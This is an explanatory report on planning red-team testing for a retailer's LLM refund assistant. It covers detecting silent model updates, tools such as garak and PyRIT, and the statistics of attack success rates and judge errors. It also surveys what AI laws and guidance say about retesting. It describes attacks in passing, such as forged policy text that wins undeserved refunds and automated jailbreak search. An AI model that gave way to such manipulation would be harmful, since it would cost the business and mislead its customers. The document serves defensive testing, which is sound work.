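| Log probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
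| B3IT | First words of 15 answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The B3IT figure comes from the later study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between the scores mean little. The cost difference is large enough to matter, though, because at $2.20 a year the retailer could afford to check every model it uses.

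Both methods also found changes in commercial services. Log probability tracking followed 189 services, some for four months or more, and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three affected models whose weights are public. It flagged none in 19 services run by OpenAI, where the average rate would have produced about six. But it did flag a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, so the choice of service matters as well as the model.

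B3IT checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the redirected Mistral model. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year. The higher rate doesn't show that silent updates are becoming more common, because the second study sampled cheap services and defined a change differently. Most detections in both studies are also unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four suppliers about changes that log probability tracking had flagged, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

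Even with a detection score of 0.9, a check can raise false alarms. If an hourly check wrongly reported a change 1% of the time, the retailer would get about 88 false alarms a year. It should repeat the probe before acting on an alarm, and send the probe directly to the supplier's model so that the retailer's own prompt edits don't trigger alarms.

Probes can miss changes too. If a fault affects only 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, a daily set of 15 questions has an 11% chance of hitting it. In a later search, B3IT found no suitable questions for 22% of the 131 services. As a further safeguard, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends "canary" tests of characteristic behaviour.

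An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a way to detect changes from longer generated text that has the same limitation, but notes that developers can use an alarm to decide where to look first. After an alarm, the retailer would run its full attack suite. If an important attack now works, the retailer can turn off the refund tool, switch to another version it has already tested, or send refund claims to staff. Having a tested alternative ready matters more here than detecting the change an hour sooner.

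### What the tools do, and what a test costs

The retailer doesn't have to build all this itself. Three widely used open-source tools automate parts of the work:

| Tool | What it automates | Who develops it |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scans a model or application with a library of attacks and matching detectors | NVIDIA and outside contributors |
| PyRIT | Runs repeatable scans and conversations that adapt to the replies, including against complete applications | Microsoft's AI red team and outside contributors |
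| Promptfoo | Generates attacks, scores the answers and runs from a delivery pipeline | Promptfoo's team, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 |

According to NVIDIA, garak runs every active attack by default. That makes a first scan easy to run, but the scan isn't tailored to refunds. Microsoft's *PyRIT* can operate a web page as a user would, so it can test the retailer's chat window along with everything behind it. Promptfoo lets a company write its own policy and give the judge examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers.

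The companies that make these tools also have a financial interest in the models they test. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and continue the open-source project. OpenAI's *Red teaming* now directs developers to Promptfoo and offers large customers a managed service. Microsoft also sells access to hosted models. There's no evidence here that either company weakens its tests, and anyone can inspect the open code. Still, a retailer that uses an OpenAI model could reasonably run another developer's tool to see whether it finds the same flaws.

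Staff have to decide which refunds are legitimate, how much risk the retailer should accept and whether a new tool belongs in the assistant. They have to write those decisions down as rules before the testing software can check the assistant against them.

Replaying stored attacks is quick. Tests in Maiorano's study took a median of 4.7 seconds each, and a run of 133 took about 13 minutes. At 4.7 seconds each, the retailer's 200 attacks would take about 16 minutes, which is short enough to replay them after every prompt edit.

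Searching for new attacks takes longer. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested an automated attacker on 211 harmful behaviours across five models. The attacker needed a median of 24 queries to the target model per behaviour, compared with up to 10,000 for an earlier method. If the retailer tested 100 behaviours at 24 queries each, sending the 2,400 queries one after another would take about three hours at the speed in Maiorano's study. With the earlier method at its maximum, it would take 54 days.

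The figure of 24 probably understates how many queries the retailer would need. REPRO used the same judge model to guide its search and to determine when it had succeeded, so some searches may have stopped at an answer that a person wouldn't consider harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested single-message attacks on models alone, rather than on complete applications with filters and tools. Even if the retailer needed ten times as many queries, the search would take about 31 hours, or less if it ran several at once. That is too slow for every wording edit but manageable for the four model changes the retailer makes each year.

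## How many test runs does it take to tell a regression from chance?

The retailer can replay its 200 stored attacks in about 16 minutes because it tries each one once. But a language model can answer the same message differently each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the program.

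Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict across the 20 answers, such as a refusal in one and full compliance in another. For one model, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 only 92.5% of the time. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests still got more than one verdict, partly because the judge model was inconsistent. Larsen sent plain requests, not disguised attacks, and larger models may be more consistent.

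An attack has some fixed probability of success on each attempt, and the retailer can only estimate it by repeating the attack. A regression is a rise in that probability, which a single pass or fail can't show.

### Rare successes

Suppose a forged policy paragraph gets an undeserved refund in 2% of attempts. All *n* attempts fail with probability 0.98ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

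With 50 attempts, the chance of seeing the attack work at least once is 64%, so more than a third of such tests would record it as blocked. The retailer needs 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

The same assistant could therefore have a published attack success rate of 2% or 64%, depending on whether the tester scores each attempt separately or counts a set of 50 as a success if any attempt works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens comparing the two figures to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The higher figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience, and an attacker who changed the message after each failure would do better still.

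If none of the retailer's *n* attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 failed attacks, this gives the 1% limit mentioned earlier, because an attack with a 1% success rate would fail 300 independent attempts in a row only about 5% of the time. A 1% rate may still be unsafe. If the assistant faces ten serious attacks a day, one will succeed every ten days on average.

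### Comparing two versions

It takes many more attempts to show that a new version is worse than the old one. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of attempts needed on each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The factor 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. This means the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between identical versions and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts per version. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, automates this kind of calculation.

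With only 200 attempts per version, the retailer would miss this doubling nearly four times in five. Smaller rises are even harder to detect because the difference is squared in the formula. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). One of Kaplan's tests used 35 harmful requests and could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. If a vendor reports "no significant change" from a test of that size, the assistant may still have become ten points worse.

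Kaplan also recommends a check that needs no formula, which is to run the same version twice and compare the results as if they came from different versions. In 40 such comparisons of answers to questions about self-interest, Kaplan's method wrongly found a difference in two, as expected at a 5% significance level. If the retailer's gate often reports regressions between two runs of the same assistant, it is flagging chance variation.

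False alarms also become more likely as the number of categories grows. Suppose a release gate tests ten independent risk categories, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a regression. A harmless change passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the gate blocks it about 40% of the time. With 56 changes a year, the retailer would investigate about 22 false alarms, and its developers might start to ignore the gate.

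The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by ten and test each category at the 0.5% level, which brings the total risk of a false alarm back to about 5%. But the stricter level raises the number of attempts needed per version in each category from 1,140 to about 1,930. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, applies the 0.5% level only to the strongest result and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. The groups of related tests that Muse and colleagues recommend need a similar correction if a decline in any one group can block a release.

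### One prompt many times, or many prompts once?

The 1,140 attempts have to be independent, so they can't all be repeats of one forged policy paragraph. Those repeats would measure precisely how well that paragraph works, but not how well an email from someone posing as a manager would work.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. Let μ be the average success rate, σ the standard deviation of the success rate from prompt to prompt, *n* the number of prompts and *k* the number of attempts with each. Then

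variance of the measured rate = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(*nk*) + σ²/*n*.

Repeating prompts increases *k*, which shrinks only the first term. Only new prompts shrink the second. Suppose one attack prompt in ten works 20% of the time and the others never work, so that μ is 2% and σ is 6 percentage points:

| Test | Attempts | Standard error of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 | 0.44 points |
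| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 1,000 | 0.72 points |
| 100 prompts, repeated without limit | Unlimited | 0.60 points |

Even unlimited repeats of 100 prompts are less informative than 1,000 prompts tried once.

In its safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. But all 15 successes were in one scenario. If the 14 scenarios were a random sample, the share of similar scenarios that are vulnerable could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%.

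Paraphrases of the same prompt also aren't independent tests. Kaplan worded each question about self-interest in six ways and counted each set of six as a single independent unit. Treating related prompts as independent makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addressed this problem with "clustered" standard errors.

Repeating the same test is still useful for some purposes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST, which published the report, explains that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. The retailer should repeat a particular forgery to check whether last month's repair still stops it, but it needs a variety of forgeries to estimate how well the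 assistant will handle those that customers invent.

### Using the same prompts on both versions

The retailer can save runs by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions. With different prompts, the new version might look worse just because it got the harder ones.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of model results and found that pairing typically halves the variance of the difference. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging several answers to each question reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

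For yes-or-no results, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts whose result changed. Suppose the retailer sends the same 600 attack prompts to both versions. Twelve succeed against the old version and 24 against the new one, with 15 newly succeeding and 3 newly failing. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. At these rates of change, about 580 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the regression, about half the 1,140 needed without pairing.

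The saving from pairing depends on the two versions reacting alike to most prompts. If every attack had the same 2% chance of working, an attack's result on the old version wouldn't help predict its result on the new one, and pairing would save nothing. Wang studied tests of ability rather than attacks, so the retailer should measure the saving on its own prompts before it halves the size of its test.

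### When the judge model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a success. When a judge model has to decide, it makes two kinds of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these distort a score. Applied to attacks, let θ be the true success rate, *q*₁ the share of real successes that the judge recognises (its sensitivity) and *q*₀ the share of failed attacks that it correctly labels as failures (its specificity). Then

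measured rate = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the results would be:

| | True rate | Real successes the judge recognises | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| New version | 4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

The true rate has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by only a quarter, so detecting the change takes about 3,790 attempts per version instead of 1,140. Nearly three quarters of the old version's apparent successes are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise found that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare.

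Lee and colleagues reverse the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (measured rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This recovers 2% and 4%, provided the retailer knows how accurate its judge is. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, a measured rate of 6.7% would correspond to a true rate of 4.3%, more than double the first estimate. People would have to check about 1,800 failed attacks to estimate the specificity to within one percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The denominator is zero for a judge that guesses at random, so no correction is possible.

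Measured error rates vary widely with the task. Kaplan's judge matched reviewers on 71 of 72 answers when its only task was to detect whether a model had refused a harmful request. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that compared comments on scientific papers had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. But in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of conversations in which agents handled transactions caught only about one in five failure patterns. If a judge with 20% sensitivity finds no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the true rate is about 5%, rather than the 1% it would be if the judge missed nothing.

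Judges do worst on answers that models give under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 such answers. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing on average. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58% on another's. The judges would probably be more accurate in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to classify.

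Software that only checks for refusal phrases can overstate how often attacks succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating harmful requests unchanged appeared to succeed 100% of the time under such a check, compared with 50% when a judge model scored the responses and 42% in an informal manual review.

Kaplan is partly right that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same for both versions. In the example above, the false alarms nearly cancel, but the difference still shrinks from 2 points to 1.7. The biases may also change with the model. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If a new model's style lowered the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 66%, the measured rate would fall from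 8.4% to 7.4% even if the true rate stayed at 4%, and the retailer would record an improvement. After a model change, human reviewers should therefore check a fresh sample of answers from both versions.

### Testing often or testing precisely

A fixed budget can pay for many small tests or a few large ones. Suppose the retailer can afford 24,000 attempts a year, always splits them equally between the old and new versions, and starts from a 2% success rate. Without pairing or judge errors, the formula for comparing two versions gives roughly:

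| Comparisons per year | Attempts per version | Rise detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 56, one for each change | 214 | From 2% to 7.8% |
| 12 | 1,000 | From 2% to 4.2% |
| 4 | 3,000 | From 2% to 3.1% |
| 1 | 12,000 | From 2% to 2.5% |

Testing every change finds large regressions within days but usually misses a doubling of the failure rate. The yearly test can detect a rise of half a percentage point, though up to a year after it happens.

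The more each attempt costs, the harder it is to test both often and precisely. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex agent can cost $5 to $15 per run, so a check with 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But the paper's own experiments used simpler agents and cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each. The retailer's 24,000 attempts would cost about $720 at that price and $120,000 at $5 each. A company with a cheap chat assistant may be able to test both often and precisely, at least where a program can check the results. Having people check the answers could easily cost more than the runs.

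Where runs are expensive, a sensible compromise is to replay the stored attacks after every change and save the large test for a new model or another major release. One newly successful attack in the replay isn't enough reason to block a change. If each of the 200 attacks worked 2% of the time, about four would succeed in any run, and often a different four. Before blocking the change, the retailer should rerun the attack many times on both versions and leave the original result out of the comparison. If the attack works equally often on the old version, the edit didn't cause the problem, but the retailer still has a flaw to fix.

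The large test needs many different prompts, and it should compare the new version with the one that passed the last large test, not with last week's version. Five edits that each raise the attack success rate by half a percentage point would take it from 2% to 4.5%, and the small tests would probably fail to detect each increase.

The retailer shouldn't switch off the model's reasoning to save money on tests, because customers use the model with reasoning on and extra runs won't correct for the difference. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two were indistinguishable on questions about self-interest. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

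### Stopping a test early

A fixed sample size wastes runs when the answer is obvious after the first hundred. A sequential test checks the results after each run and stops once they give strong enough evidence for or against a regression.

The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the retailer treats the old version's 2% rate as known and wants to decide whether the new version's rate is 2% or 4%. It keeps a score of how many times as likely the results are at 4% as at 2%, starting at 1. Each success doubles the score, because a success is twice as likely at 4%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the retailer blocks the version if the score reaches 16 and accepts it if the score falls to 0.21.

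Four successes in the first four attempts would block the version, while 76 failures in a row would clear it. On average, the test needs about 210 attempts if the true rate is 2% and 240 if it is 4%, compared with about 390 for a test of the same question with a fixed number of attempts. Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78% in tests of three kinds of agent. The saving depends on how clear the difference is. A true rate of 3% would keep this test running longer because it fits neither hypothesis well.

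The retailer can't get the same benefit by running an ordinary test and stopping when the result first looks significant, because checking five times at equal intervals raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, stresses that early stopping needs a valid sequential rule. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one tool for this, a confidence sequence, which is a running margin of error that stays valid however often the tester checks the results.

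Sequential tests also have drawbacks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point varies from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that users must decide beforehand how large a decline they can accept. The Bayesian stopping rules in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) assume that prompts come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the test. If the retailer always ran its refund attacks first, it might stop before reaching the privacy attacks. An unannounced model update during the test would mix data from two models in one result.

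Sequential methods can also reduce human labelling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a judge model to choose which answers people should label. Labelling continues until the results show whether the update is better, worse or unchanged within a set tolerance. The judge can't replace human labellers, and the paper cites an earlier result that correcting a judge's scores with human labels reduces the number of labels needed by at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

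## What do AI laws and official guidance say about when to test?

Most official texts on AI list the stages and changes that call for a test, but few set an interval, and they leave the number of attempts to the tester. They therefore don't determine whether the retailer should run 56 small comparisons a year or one large one. Most are also voluntary. The binding ones mainly cover uses such as credit scoring and medical devices, or the developers of the largest models, so they impose few testing duties on a company with a refund assistant.

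### Advice to test again after changes

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has a chapter on when to red-team. The advice is voluntary and is for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The institute recommends that the red team analyse risks from the planning phase, so that developers have less to redo when an attack succeeds later. The first exercise is normally held before release and should cover the whole application, although a team can test a large system in parts.

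After release, the institute recommends periodic exercises "as necessary" and lists several reasons for one:

| Reason to test again | What it might mean for the retailer |
|---|---|
| New threats or unexpected problems | Researchers publish a jailbreak that the retailer has never tried |
| Drift, a change in the world around the system | A new consumer law makes a once-correct answer about returns wrong |
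| New or changed security measures | The developers replace the filter on customers' messages |
| Further training of the model | The retailer fine-tunes the model on last year's support conversations |
| Changes to the system prompt | A developer adds the sentence about late deliveries |

The first row covers new attacks on an unchanged application. The list doesn't mention new tools or silent updates to a hosted model, but the institute presents it as a set of key scenarios, not a complete list. A silent update that someone notices could also count as an unexpected problem.

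The guide's full process has 15 steps, from the decision to form a red team to a follow-up on the repairs. The institute intends the full process for the exercise before release and lets teams select the steps they need afterwards, so the retailer doesn't have to repeat all 15 after every weekly prompt edit, which would be impractical. A team can test the application one subsystem at a time and then assess the whole, or concentrate on a single threat. After connecting product reviews, for example, the retailer could test only attacks hidden in reviews. Under the guide's "as necessary" wording, the retailer still has to decide whether a one-sentence edit needs any exercise.

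The generative AI edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is also voluntary. NIST suggests adversarial testing "at a regular cadence" and evaluating safeguards both before deployment and on an ongoing basis. It gives no interval and expects each organisation to decide how often to review its risks. A retailer could therefore claim to follow this advice whether it tests once a year or every night.

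NIST is more specific about changes, recommending a new risk assessment after fine-tuning, after adding retrieval, and when a company uses someone else's model for a purpose the initial tests didn't cover. It also suggests warning systems to detect when people start using an application in a new domain. The customer's question about headphones and pacemakers would justify such a warning.

NIST suggests that companies re-evaluate a fine-tuned model's safety features when the risk exceeds what they are willing to tolerate, but a company would often need the evaluation to find out whether it does. NIST also suggests verifying that fine-tuning hasn't compromised safety controls, and it attaches no such condition. This second suggestion fits better with Cao and colleagues' results on harmless training data.

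NIST also suggests that contracts with AI suppliers state who is responsible for changes to a system over time. Such a clause could help with silent updates, although a small customer may have little power to negotiate one. A companion document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), adds AI-specific practices to NIST's general framework for secure software. NIST wrote it for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers of those systems.

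### When is an update "major"?

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but the government wrote it partly as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted most of the code's wording in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

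Both documents use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The difference matters for timing:

| Occasion | What the company does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Before release to operators or users | The developer tests the system as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| Before deployment | The operator tests it with the developer's support | Shall |
| Choosing a released model | The company runs evaluations of the model again | Shall |
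| A new or updated setting, at any stage | The company reconsiders the threats and manages the risks | Shall |
| A major system update | The developer treats it as a new version and repeats the security testing | Should |

The retailer builds and runs its assistant, so it would probably count as a developer and an operator. It couldn't rely on its model supplier's evaluations because, according to the third row, it should run its own.

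The higher refund limit was hard to classify under the payment-card rules, but it is clearly an updated setting, so the retailer would have to reconsider the threats. It wouldn't necessarily have to attack the assistant again, because that is only recommended, and only for a major update.

Neither the UK government nor ETSI defines "major", so the retailer could classify its four yearly model changes as major and its 52 prompt edits as minor. Yet Rodríguez Salgado's experiment showed that adding a single sentence can, in some contexts, make a model much less safe.

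ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends including penetration testing and red-teaming for any major update. In one of its examples, a chatbot's developer switches to a new major version of the language model and should run automated tests to check that the guardrails still work. In another, a company that offers a language model to other developers releases a major version with new API endpoints (new ways for outside software to call the model), and the guide recommends penetration tests and red-teaming. The retailer could therefore read the guide as asking for either a short automated run or a full exercise after the same model change.

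The chatbot example also seems to depend on how the supplier numbers its models. Anthropic's move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks like a minor version change, but Franco's attacks worked more often against Fable 5.1.

ETSI's guidance is least convincing on gradual change. In its example, the chatbot's operator takes no steps to detect drift because users' messages don't train the model. But a hosted model can change for other reasons, as the redirected Mistral model did. The guide suggests tracking how many conversations need a human, which might reveal a decline. The standard also advises developers to log changes to system prompts and to offer previews and versioned APIs, so customers can test a new model before switching to it.

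### The EU's binding rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is legally binding, but its main testing duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. An ordinary refund assistant isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the retailer also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness and decide who could pay in instalments.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. ETSI notes that a company that operates someone else's system can also become a provider by changing it. The provider must test the system as appropriate during development, and always before it goes on the market or into use. It must also define its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing. This requirement resembles the written contract that Chishti and colleagues propose for model updates.

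After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and regularly review its risk management. The Act doesn't set an interval for further red-teaming, but it requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

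Whether a change meets the definition depends on its effect, not its size. A one-sentence edit to the system prompt could qualify if it made the credit assistant so easy to manipulate that it no longer met the Act's security requirements. This is more sensible than counting edited lines, but the provider can often learn an edit's effect only by testing it. The definition is therefore much more useful for deciding when to repeat the formal assessment than for deciding when to test.

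*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A private company's system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, which the Act's preamble treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. A company with an older system therefore has a reason to describe its changes as minor.

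### A yearly audit for the largest developers

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The retailer's model supplier may have to comply, but calling that supplier's model doesn't by itself make the retailer subject to the requirement.

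A yearly schedule suits audits better than red-team exercises. An auditor can examine a year's records of tests, incidents and releases, including those for versions no longer in use, whereas a red team can attack only the versions it can access. The Illinois rule is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers consider yearly red-teaming sufficient.

Separate rules in the EU's AI Act require developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, to carry out and document adversarial testing of the model. This duty too falls on the supplier, and the Act sets no yearly schedule for it.

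### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that addresses frequent updates more directly. A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for AI software that developers improve by retraining. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them.

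The FDA's guidance on these plans, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the data it will use and the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and each change passes its tests.

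Suppose a company sells software that helps dermatologists find suspicious moles in photographs from one type of camera. Its plan might allow a second camera if the software still detects at least 95% of cancers in a new set of images. The company could then release retrained software that detects 96% and meets the plan's other conditions, but not software that detects 93%. A version that patients use at home without a doctor would need a separate review because it would change the device's intended use.

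The retailer has no regulator to approve such a plan, but its security team could do so. The plan could set out which tests a wording edit or a new model has to pass. A tool that issues gift vouchers would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The main benefit is that someone decides which changes are significant before there is a release to delay, whereas the companies that Hagdahl criticised decided only afterwards.

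The model fits LLM applications imperfectly. A plan can include only changes that somebody foresees, which rules out most silent updates. Its tests may also go out of date, because attackers adapt to the retailer's filters, whereas moles don't adapt to the software. A retailer that borrowed the idea should write a protocol that requires testing with current attacks, not just the ones the security team knew about when it approved the plan.

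### How far the texts agree

| Text | Who must comply | What prompts a test or review |
|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Nobody | Release, then changes and new threats; also periodic exercises with no set interval |
| NIST | Nobody | Deployment, then fine-tuning, retrieval and new uses; also regular tests with no set interval |
| UK government and ETSI | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts the text | Release and deployment, then major updates |
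| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mostly providers of high-risk systems | Development and release, then substantial modification |
| FDA change control plans | Device manufacturers that choose to have a plan | Each planned change |
| Illinois audits | Large frontier developers | The date, once a year |

Apart from the Illinois audits, these texts agree that testing should come before release and that some later changes require further testing. OWASP recommends the same. But their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several were not written independently. ETSI's standard grew out of the UK code, the UK government lists NIST and OWASP among its references, and the Japan AI Safety Institute says that it took international alignment into account. The UK government (2025) has also promised to update its code to mirror ETSI's version, so those two will continue to agree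 regardless of the evidence.

The texts differ most on whether small changes should prompt new testing. Japan's guide lists an edited system prompt as a possible reason for a new red-teaming exercise, while the UK code and ETSI's standard recommend logging such edits and testing again after major updates. The FDA's procedure is the clearest, but only because each manufacturer has to write its own list of changes and get it approved.

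The retailer will therefore have to define "significant change" itself. It could automatically count any change to the model, tools, document sources, permissions or spending limits as significant. For any other change, it could run the stored attacks and treat the change as significant if the results get worse.
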